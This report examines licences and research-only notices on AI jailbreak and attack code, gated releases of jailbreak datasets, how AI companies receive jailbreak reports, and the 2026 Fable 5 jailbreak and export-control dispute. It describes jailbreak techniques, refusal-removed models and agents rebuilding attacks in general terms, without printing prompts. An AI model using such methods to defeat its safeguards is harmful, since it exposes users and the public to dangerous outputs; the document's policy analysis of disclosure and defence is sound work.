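The right to sue normally belongs to the copyright owner, which may be the researchers or their university. Someone who lost money to a scam email would need a different legal claim. Contractor and colleagues recognised that an independent developer might be unable to afford to sue a large company. They suggested that developers keep public lists of violations and bring joint cases with volunteer lawyers. An anonymous fraudster in another country would be even harder to sue, because the developer would first have to identify them.

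Large AI companies can afford to sue over breaches of their terms, but many trained their models on material from websites whose own terms forbid automated copying. If such a company persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly, the ruling might help those websites win cases against it.

By early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, although there had been clear opportunities. People had used versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence prohibited. When the San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images in August 2024, the case relied on California's unfair-competition law, not the licence. A public official could bring that case without owning the model or proving that anyone had accepted its terms.

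Winning a lawsuit might achieve little for the licensor. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* notes that Jacobsen might have struggled to prove one for software he gave away. A court order to stop using the code would be more useful against a company than against a criminal who could ignore it. The sample licence also lets the author disable the software remotely, but anyone with the source code could find and delete that feature.

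### Rewriting the attack from the paper

Copyright protects the text of a program, but section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes the method from protection "regardless of the form" in which someone describes it. A person who reads the Tanager paper and writes a new program that carries out the same attack has copied nothing the licence covers. They need not credit the group or pass on the list of forbidden uses, and they can publish the new program under the MIT licence.

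The licence on the original code would also not apply to someone who had an AI agent rebuild the attack from the paper, as Fang and colleagues did. Rebuilding it from the repository is legally riskier, since a close translation of Tanager into another programming language could still infringe copyright. But courts exclude from copyright protection the parts of a program that its function dictates, and those parts may make up nearly all of a short attack program.

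A contract is unlikely to close this gap. Readers of a public paper haven't agreed to anything, and a court might well strike down a term that stopped them from using a published idea. The licence could delay only people who need the original code and are willing to obey its terms. The most dangerous users are either skilled enough to rebuild the attack or unlikely to read the licence.

### What the licences can still do

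The best argument for responsible-use licences is that they can influence people who would never end up in court. Companies often have lawyers review a software licence before staff may use the software. Contractor and colleagues expected companies to follow use restrictions voluntarily because lawsuits are expensive. Henderson and Lemley agree that the terms may influence corporate users even where the law is doubtful. They cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to contracts even when a court wouldn't enforce them.

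This effect is not always desirable for attack code. A bank's lawyers might reject Tanager because they can't tell whether a broad clause on deception covers a test in which staff make the bank's own chatbot write a scam email. The bank would then lose a way of finding the weakness, but a fraudster could still use the code. The licence of the model being tested can cause the same problem. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to bypass the model's safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research.

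Other laws give AI companies little help in enforcing such a ban. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards is not the kind of circumvention the DMCA prohibits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing a computer system they are allowed to use. Researchers may still hesitate, because a company can threaten them or close their accounts without proving anything in court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones.

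Licences can also support takedown requests. In March 2023 Meta asked GitHub to remove unofficial copies of its Llama model on copyright grounds. Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. The Tanager group would have a stronger claim because its members wrote the source code. It could ask sites to remove copies that lacked the licence, but it would have to keep finding new ones, as the film studios did with DeCSS.

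Use restrictions are easier to enforce when the owner keeps control of the system. In January 2024 OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate, in conversations with voters. It did not have to sue. The Tanager group could also close the accounts of users who broke its restrictions if it offered its attack only as a hosted tool.

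A licence also records what its author considers unacceptable, and legislators can build on that. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to put hidden labels in the content their systems produce and, when they license a system, to require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling feature. A company that learns a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A legislature could impose similar duties on people who distribute attack code, although the limits on government action would then apply. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that ban harmful uses directly, because private terms work only when a company wants to enforce them.

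### The open-source objection

Many programmers object to use restrictions on principle. The free-software movement holds that people should be able to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute changed versions. The Open Source Definition, which most of the software industry accepts, doesn't allow licences to discriminate against "fields of endeavor". A licence that forbids military or medical uses is therefore not open source, even if anyone can read the code.

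Restrictive licences also make it harder in practice to build new software from existing parts. Version 3 of the GPL, a common open-source licence, doesn't let people add new limits when they pass the code on, so a researcher who builds an attack on GPL code can't attach a RAIL list to it. Where several parts come with different lists, the finished program will probably have to follow the strictest combination. Someone who wanted to compare 30 attacks in one test system might have to reconcile 30 sets of forbidden uses.

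Supporters reply that without these licences some authors would release nothing. The 2024 study included interviews with four developers who had chosen responsible-use licences, and they commonly described a tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how others would use it. If a cautious author will publish code that defenders need only under such a licence, the licence does some good even if nobody enforces it. But the release also gives attackers the code, so the argument is stronger for code used mainly by defenders than for a universal jailbreak that still works.

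Authors also have to decide on any restrictions before release, because they cannot take back an open-source licence from people who already have the material. In April 2024 Microsoft released a model called WizardLM 2 under the Apache licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic outputs. Other people had already downloaded and reshared it, which the licence still allowed. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes licences that would let an author add restrictions later or withdraw permission altogether. The author would have to act in good faith, apply the change to everyone and give users time to comply.

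Under such a licence, the Tanager group could publish freely and tighten the terms if criminals began to use the code. Everyone who had passed the code on would also have to pass on the new terms. Gagnon and colleagues accept that changes to the licence files would probably not reach every later user, and a fraudster who did see the new terms could keep using the old copy.

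## Research-only notices on AI attack code since 2023

Few researchers who publish AI attack code seem to use a responsible-use licence. More often they choose an ordinary open-source licence, add a sentence saying that the code is for research, and sometimes withhold some of the material. Withholding material takes more effort than adding a sentence and makes their results harder to check, so it is better evidence that they took the risk of misuse seriously.

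### From full release to partial release

In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated way of producing jailbreaks, along with the code, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They acknowledged that readers could use it to get harmful content from public chatbots, but thought it "proper to disclose this research in full" because the method was easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared, and they believed any dedicated team would eventually find it. People were also sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely, so they expected the release to do relatively little extra harm "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as companies let models act on their own.

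*DrAttack* (2024) has open code and makes a similar argument, that the technique was simple enough for attackers to discover anyway. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, also publish their prompts and scoring tools. One of these, JailbreakBench, requires people who submit attacks to release them openly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page lists the benchmark's licence as MIT, although the creators of submitted material keep their copyright.

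Maple and colleagues, by contrast, withheld the prompts, templates and code for their 2026 jailbreak benchmark and did not name the attacks they had used. Because nobody can take back a published result, they treated each release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They work with MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests and was previously more open. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) put the software under the Apache licence and the other material under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

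Researchers also withhold test prompts to keep scores reliable, so withholding does not always indicate a fear of misuse. If the prompts are public, a company can train its model on them and score well without making the model safer. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of harmful tasks for testing AI agents, keeps 132 of its 440 tasks private for this reason.

Many releases fall between these extremes. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) is mainly a defence for AI agents, published with the code that tests it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) and *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) are collections of test material, and *REPRO* (2026) is a tool that generates jailbreaks. *PAST2HARM* (2026) tests the safeguards of image-generating systems. *Willing but Unable* (2026) studies code-writing models whose refusals the researchers had removed.

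The table compares twelve releases, all with a public description of their licence or access conditions. Some are early releases that other researchers often reuse, and others are less familiar ones from 2026. The sample is small, and people who describe their release conditions are probably more careful than average. The entries show what they announced, including plans for after a paper's acceptance. A dash means that the description does not cover the point.

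| Release | Licence | Notice or stated purpose | Who can get the material | Held back from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | MIT | Warning that it can help produce harmful content | Anyone | Nothing |
| *DrAttack* | MIT | Research only | Anyone | – |
| JailbreakBench, as listed by Stanford AIMS Lab | MIT | – | Anyone | – |
| *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* | Apache 2.0 for software; Creative Commons for the rest | Rules on using the test and reporting results | Anyone | – |
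| *Hallucination as Exploit* | MIT for code; Creative Commons for data | Not for offensive tools | Anyone, without registering | – |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Creative Commons | Research on agent safety | Users who pass a gate on Hugging Face | The dataset, unless the user has access |
| *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* | MIT for the authors' own work; source terms for prompts | Defensive research | Code: anyone. Prompts: researchers on request | Prompts |
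| *Willing but Unable* | – | Research purpose required for the altered models | Test code: anyone. Altered models: academics on request | Altered models, the scripts that make them, unsafe code samples |
| *PAST2HARM* | – | Safety research | Full data: vetted researchers who sign an agreement | Part of the dataset |
| *REPRO* | – | Defensive research | Code: anyone. Attacks found: affected companies on request | Attacks found |
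| *ADVERSA* | – | Mainly defensive testing | Tools: anyone. Full material: researchers on request | Successful prompts; two of five test objectives |
| Maple and colleagues | – | – | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | Prompts, templates, code, names of attacks, some results |

Seven of the twelve releases name a licence, and none of those licences limits use to research. Any such limit on these seven has to come from a notice, an access gate or separate terms.

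### A research notice beside an MIT licence

*DrAttack* combines a permissive licence and a restrictive notice in one sentence, describing its code as "available under the MIT License and intended exclusively for research purposes". The MIT licence permits a company that sells chatbot testing to copy the code into its product "without restriction", on the sole condition that it keeps the copyright notice and the licence text with its copies.

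The word "intended" only describes what the researchers hoped for. They add that use outside research "is not advised", which is advice rather than a condition. They also call such use "incompatible with the original access conditions", which sounds more like a legal limit.

That phrase depends on conditions attached to the material the researchers built on. *DrAttack* lists AdvBench (the test requests from Zou and colleagues' release), JailbreakBench and HarmBench as MIT-licensed. EasyJailbreak, another component, is under GPL version 3, which also allows running the code for any purpose. The researchers also tested models under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which forbids certain uses but does not limit users to research. The listed licences therefore give little support to a research-only rule for the code.

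The researchers could argue that the notice narrows the licence's permission because a user should read the two together. No court appears to have decided such a case. The argument looks weak, because the licence is the document that grants permission and its wording is explicit. Courts also often resolve ambiguity against the party that wrote the document.

A user may never see a research-only notice. The *DrAttack* notice is in an appendix to the paper, and someone who finds a copy of the code may read only the licence file. Authors who want a research limit to bind users should put it in the licence, as in the AI Pubs RAIL licence.

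The notice may still make a company's lawyers cautious, and it records the authors' purpose for any later free-speech case or prosecution. The notice in *Hallucination as Exploit* is a more useful record than most because it lists particular research uses and rules out building offensive tools, attacking live AI agents and defeating safeguards in working systems. But anyone can get the paper's MIT-licensed code without registering or signing an agreement, so the extra detail gives the authors no more control over who uses it.

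### Gates and request forms

A gate makes people ask for access before they download anything. The owner can then find out who they are, refuse them or require them to accept terms. This solves a problem with ordinary licence files, which users can leave unopened.

The conditions for access vary. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* promises access to "bona fide researchers" doing defensive work. *Willing but Unable* requires anyone who wants the altered models to give an institutional affiliation and a research purpose. *PAST2HARM* gives the full data only to vetted researchers, under a data use agreement. This is the strongest of the three arrangements because a named person makes a promise directly to the data's owner.

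An open licence can undermine gated access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* plans to gate its dataset on Hugging Face, but the dataset's Creative Commons licence lets anyone who receives it share it if they give credit. The first approved user could therefore post a public copy that others could download without approval. The project also plans to add usage terms. If those terms forbid reposting, they will conflict with the licence, much as the *DrAttack* notice does.

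The malicious-code prompt bank combines prompts from four earlier collections. Two were already under the MIT licence, so anyone who finds the originals can get those prompts despite the bank's access restriction. The other two had no explicit licence when they were released. The researchers included them on the theory that research use is fair use, and promised to remove prompt text within thirty days if its original author asked. The restriction therefore mostly protects the work of combining and labelling the prompts.

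Gates can also exclude legitimate researchers. Harry Owiredu-Ashley, who wrote *ADVERSA*, is an independent researcher and might not meet a requirement for institutional affiliation. A dishonest applicant with a university address could easily meet it and invent a research purpose. Gates probably work best against casual users and people who don't want to give their names.

### Withholding prompts but releasing the tool

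*REPRO* withholds the attacks it discovered but includes the code, strategies and starting prompts. It states that people can use these to "generate their own attack corpora". *ADVERSA* withholds successful prompts on the ground that their exact wording could help attackers without adding much to research. But the released tools include an AI model that Owiredu-Ashley trained to write such prompts.

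In both cases, withholding stops someone from copying a working prompt off the page, but it does much less to stop someone who can run the tool. Owiredu-Ashley used four high-end data-centre chips for his attacking model, so running the tool is not free, but people can rent such chips. Withholding probably most affects amateurs who want a quick result.

Researchers disagree about whether to publish templates, the reusable patterns from which people make individual prompts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) withholds its successful templates and shares them only with the companies whose models they affect. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* publishes its templates on the grounds that defenders need to see the patterns that get past filters. Publication can help a small company that runs someone else's model and might not be on a private disclosure list, but it also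 gives attackers the same patterns before every company has had time to respond.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) includes full transcripts of attacks on open-weight models but withholds the text that worked on commercial services, to prevent immediate exploitation. This makes some sense, because withholding an attack gives a company time to patch a hosted model but doesn't protect open-weight copies that people already have. However, Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks built on open models also worked on several commercial chatbots, so publishing only the open-weight results doesn't necessarily protect commercial services.

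The 2026 MLCommons benchmark withholds both tools and prompts, which avoids the main weakness of releasing one without the other but prevents most outsiders from repeating the tests. Maple and colleagues try to compensate by publishing their scoring rules and measured error rates and giving authorised reviewers access to the full evidence. One member organisation had reviewed the attack implementations by the time of publication. Because the benchmark uses only known kinds of attack, drawn from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, withholding it cannot make the underlying methods secret again. It does deny attackers a convenient collection of attacks and details of which models are weakest against each.

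### Telling companies first

Researchers can notify companies under any of these release policies. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies first and then published everything, and *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) also reported all the vulnerabilities it found before publication. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* went to the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, but disclosure was still under way when the paper was submitted. The *REPRO* team will give its attacks to an affected company that asks, but a company that does not know about the paper would not know to ask.

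Zou and colleagues expected that notifying AI companies would stop some of the published strings from working, but thought it unclear whether anyone could solve the underlying problem. Their code could still generate new strings. When a release includes such code, notifying companies protects users mainly against people who copy the published strings.

### The argument that attacks are already public

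Authors who release attack material often argue that it adds little to what criminals already have. *Blind Compliance* (2026) discusses a jailbreak openly because jailbreaks circulate freely among enthusiasts but few people outside those communities study them. On this view, publication helps security researchers catch up.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompt pairs from 48 sources on Hugging Face. This makes it hard to defend withholding an old prompt that anyone can find elsewhere. But the total is a poor guide to how many still work against current models, and one new jailbreak that works may be more useful to an attacker than thousands that companies have already blocked.

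The argument can also become circular when each group cites earlier releases to justify its own, and the next group then cites that release too. Zou and colleagues were more careful, since they limited their claim to 2023 and warned that the risks would grow.

A finished product can save an attacker work even when the idea behind it is public. *Willing but Unable* notes that tools for removing a model's refusals already exist, and that anyone able to use them does not need the paper. It still rates the risk of misuse as moderate, and the altered models are available only through a request form. This is a reasonable compromise, because researchers can check the measurements without every reader getting a ready-made model that writes unsafe code.

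*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) instead justifies releasing its tests on the grounds that none of its handwritten attacks succeeded against the leading models it targets. That is good evidence of low risk for those models, but weaker evidence for older or smaller ones, which a criminal may be able to choose.

Withholding code has also become less effective because AI agents like those Fang and colleagues tested can rebuild it. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted published attacks into reusable tests. Across six methods, the tests came close to the original success rates on average, although individual methods did much better or worse. Publishing a complete method but withholding the code may therefore delay a well-equipped attacker by less than a day. Leaving out essential steps would delay attackers longer but prevent readers from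 checking the work properly.

### What conferences ask for

Conferences can require authors to think about misuse before publication, when restrictions might still work. *ContextualJailbreak* includes an ethics analysis written to fit the 2026 policy of USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. The researchers identified who might gain or suffer from the work, including AI companies, users, the wider public and themselves, since they had to read disturbing outputs. They did not treat approval from a university ethics board as enough to show that the work was ethical. Where ethical approaches conflicted, they put preventing harm and protecting people's rights first.

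Other authors fill in a checklist. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* includes one with questions about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse", and whether its authors credited existing material and respected its licence. Such questions probably help explain why many papers contain a sentence about intended use.

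This kind of checklist question requires a description but sets no minimum standard. The authors answered yes to the safeguards question because they had used reserved web addresses and no real personal data, and because the models already resisted the attacks. These precautions are sensible, but they don't limit who can use the release. A reviewer who disagreed would have to argue that the risk was high enough to require restricted access.

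Reviewers also have to judge promises that authors have not yet carried out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* and *Willing but Unable* both promise access controls after acceptance, and the controls for the malicious-code prompt bank are planned for when the authors submit the final version. By then the reviewers have finished. A conference could check these controls before publishing the paper, which would be easy for a public download page but harder for a promise to vet every applicant.

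The length of a delay can also depend on the publication schedule. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) withholds its full attack suites and detailed results until the archival version of the paper is public. This gives defenders some time, but the delay ends whether or not anyone has fixed the weaknesses.

### What hosting platforms enforce

Hugging Face provides tools to restrict downloads, but the projects above plan to set the access conditions themselves. There is little public evidence that hosting platforms check whether people obey a research-only notice after downloading.

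Platforms are better placed to remove public copies, either under their own rules, such as GitHub's policy on exploits, or in response to a copyright complaint. Ignoring a research-only notice is not by itself grounds for removal under either route. The MIT licence also lets anyone repost the code, so an author who used it would have little basis for a complaint about a copy that keeps the licence text.

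MLCommons has a more practical way to enforce the rules of its 2024 safety benchmark, because companies may want to publish official scores. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* requires anyone who publishes results to follow its terms, and warns that MLCommons may exclude those who raise their scores without making their systems correspondingly safer. MLCommons can do this even though the software is open source. Exclusion would penalise a company that wants to advertise a good result, but it would not matter to someone who downloaded the prompts to attack a chatbot.

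## How jailbreaks are reported to AI companies

Telling a company about a jailbreak before publishing it helps only if the company has a way to receive the report and someone who will act on it. Many software makers have had both for years. AI companies handle jailbreak reports in different ways, and the same company may treat a jailbreak that helps hackers quite differently from one that helps someone make a weapon.

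### Where a researcher can send a report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the available channels in August 2026. Both know these channels from experience. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They also have an interest in better channels, which would benefit researchers like them. Material published by OpenAI and Google supports most of their account.

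The table shows the main programmes. The entries for OpenAI and Google come from the companies' descriptions or press reports. Those for Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the terms of Anthropic's programmes, come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A dash means that the question does not apply or that they do not answer it.

| Company | Programme | Does it take jailbreaks? | Confidentiality | Reward for a jailbreak |
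|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty | Universal ones for biological risks, from approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | No | – | – |
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Yes, from approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Paid |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 cyber programme | Yes, from anyone | None, but researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic | None |
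| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | No; users can send feedback inside the product | – | – |
| Meta | Vulnerability programme | No | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Bug bounty | No; researchers can write to a safety email address | – | – |

OpenAI launched its public safety bounty in March 2026 for problems specific to AI, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information. The bounty excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but it is unclear whether a serious jailbreak could qualify that way.

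The Bio Bounty began as a series of short campaigns. In the round that opened in April, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026)). The pass mark is clear, but it covers only the questions OpenAI chose, and OpenAI decides whether to reward partial success. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that bounties stay open for only a month or two no longer applies to this one, but their complaint about secrecy still does, because everyone OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

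OpenAI pays more for the most serious conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a high-quality security report earns a multiple of the basic reward. OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate a bug and see what damage it could do. Attack code is therefore part of a good report, and the company has a reason to want it privately even if it would strongly object to the code being published.

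Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks before a product's release. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly, where a flaw would expose no customers.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its bounty for weapons risks. Anyone can submit a report through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and can also tell other AI companies about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic to show it had a credible process after the government cut off access to Fable 5. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted its restrictions, which fits their explanation.

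Safety is also a reason for stricter confidentiality terms on weapons jailbreaks, because dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is a poor reason to stop a researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

### Google's reason, and the companies that do not reply

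Google launched a dedicated bounty for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools inside its products instead (TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

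A bounty programme works best when one report leads to one repair, after which the company can pay the finder and close the case. A jailbreak may expose a general weakness in how a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, so blocking one version may leave many others working. OpenAI seems to see the same difficulty, since it prefers reports of flaws that can be fixed individually.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 partly supports this, since the company trained a classifier against the reported technique in less than three weeks. Even if Google is right about bounties, it could accept detailed reports without paying for them, and slow repairs are a reason to start work on them early.

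The feedback tools are a poor way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Another form lets users report unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has room to explain a method that works across many requests, which is what engineers would most need to know.

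SpaceXAI provides an address for reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he couldn't tell whether anyone was working on a fix. Without knowing that, a researcher has no sound basis for choosing a publication date. This one case doesn't show how the company treats every report, and someone may have read his.

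The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they only loosely support the ranking in the table.

### What researchers give up by signing

Suppose Tanager, the imaginary attack repository, contains a universal jailbreak that works on models from three companies. The group reports it to one company under a non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings. It is then unclear whether the group may warn the other two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard this as a serious defect, because telling several companies matters most for the jailbreaks that work on the most models.

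A researcher who won't sign has few alternatives. Many post their jailbreaks on X, where both the company and criminals may see them. Others rely on personal contacts, which most people outside the industry lack. Even Gleave, who has many such contacts, says companies dispute how severe his findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

Contests also pay people for jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes for ways of jailbreaking leading companies' models. Contests are more useful to people looking for jailbreaks than to someone who already has one to report.

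Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that companies need some confidentiality, since early publication could help attackers. They propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers permanently confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. This is stricter than the usual practice for software, where a researcher can eventually publish the exploit too. The more cautious academics already do something close to this by choice, so they would have to change little.

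### Fable 5: from release to shutdown

The best-known jailbreak report of 2026 reached the White House before Anthropic had a chance to fix anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, outside organisations and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

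Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon shared the findings with administration officials, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

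A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Hours of calls followed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the export directive against foreign users, which also covered its own foreign staff. It blocked all users because it could not reliably check their nationality at login. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

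Anthropic says it received only spoken evidence from the government. It had to work out which report officials meant, and customers lost access to the product before anyone had agreed how serious the flaw was. Coordinated disclosure would have given Anthropic the details first and time to work on a repair.

### Why the government acted

Officials gave several reasons for the export limits on Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a person familiar with the decision, who said officials suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in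 their talks about the jailbreak.

An unnamed senior official told Politico that the government had imposed the controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

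Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest on-record explanation in testimony to Congress in July. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

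Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case that it blocks as a precaution. Some officials, however, told reporters that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

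The public evidence favours Anthropic on how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic ran its own tests, but Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. The Commerce Department's AI testers later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Whether Anthropic dismissed the first warning is harder to judge, because the accounts come mostly from unnamed people on each side. Anthropic disputed whether the warning was justified, but the officials were asking how quickly the company would respond to one, so their complaint could be fair even if the flaw was minor.

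### The return, and what the order left alone

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Bove (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier, Lutnick wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed export licences (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

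In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it about significant jailbreaks, and let it test the fixes.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred Mythos and Fable. That requirement didn't stop Amazon, Moussouris or a newspaper from describing the jailbreak. On 15 June, with both models still off, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique was essentially three ordinary words.

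The publicity did little harm. Nobody could try the technique on Fable 5 that week, and the classifier blocked it by the time the model returned. Other companies' models would do the same work without a jailbreak. Publicity would have done more harm if the jailbreak had been powerful and had worked on many companies' models. Switching off two models would have left the rest exposed, and the government had not tried to keep the method secret.

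Mayer Brown gives another reason to doubt that the order was lawful. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The government lifted the order before a court ruled on it.

The episode may still affect how companies handle reports. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that takes this seriously has a strong reason to answer a jailbreak report within hours. It also has a reason to keep such reports from officials, for example through non-disclosure agreements.

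### How severe is a jailbreak?

Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about severity, and the two sides had no common measure of it. For ordinary flaws, software companies share the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Soon after the models returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers jailbreaks that help with hacking.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

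- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. An assessor may raise the level given by the total, for example when the company can't fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it.

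Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component that many programs use. If someone had jailbroken a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would get a serious grade. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is graded CJS-0, because every security scanner detects it.

If Anthropic's tests correctly showed that other models found the same flaws, the Amazon technique would also score zero or close to it. That score would have supported Anthropic's position in its dispute with the government. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but officials might reasonably want someone other than Anthropic to run the comparison.

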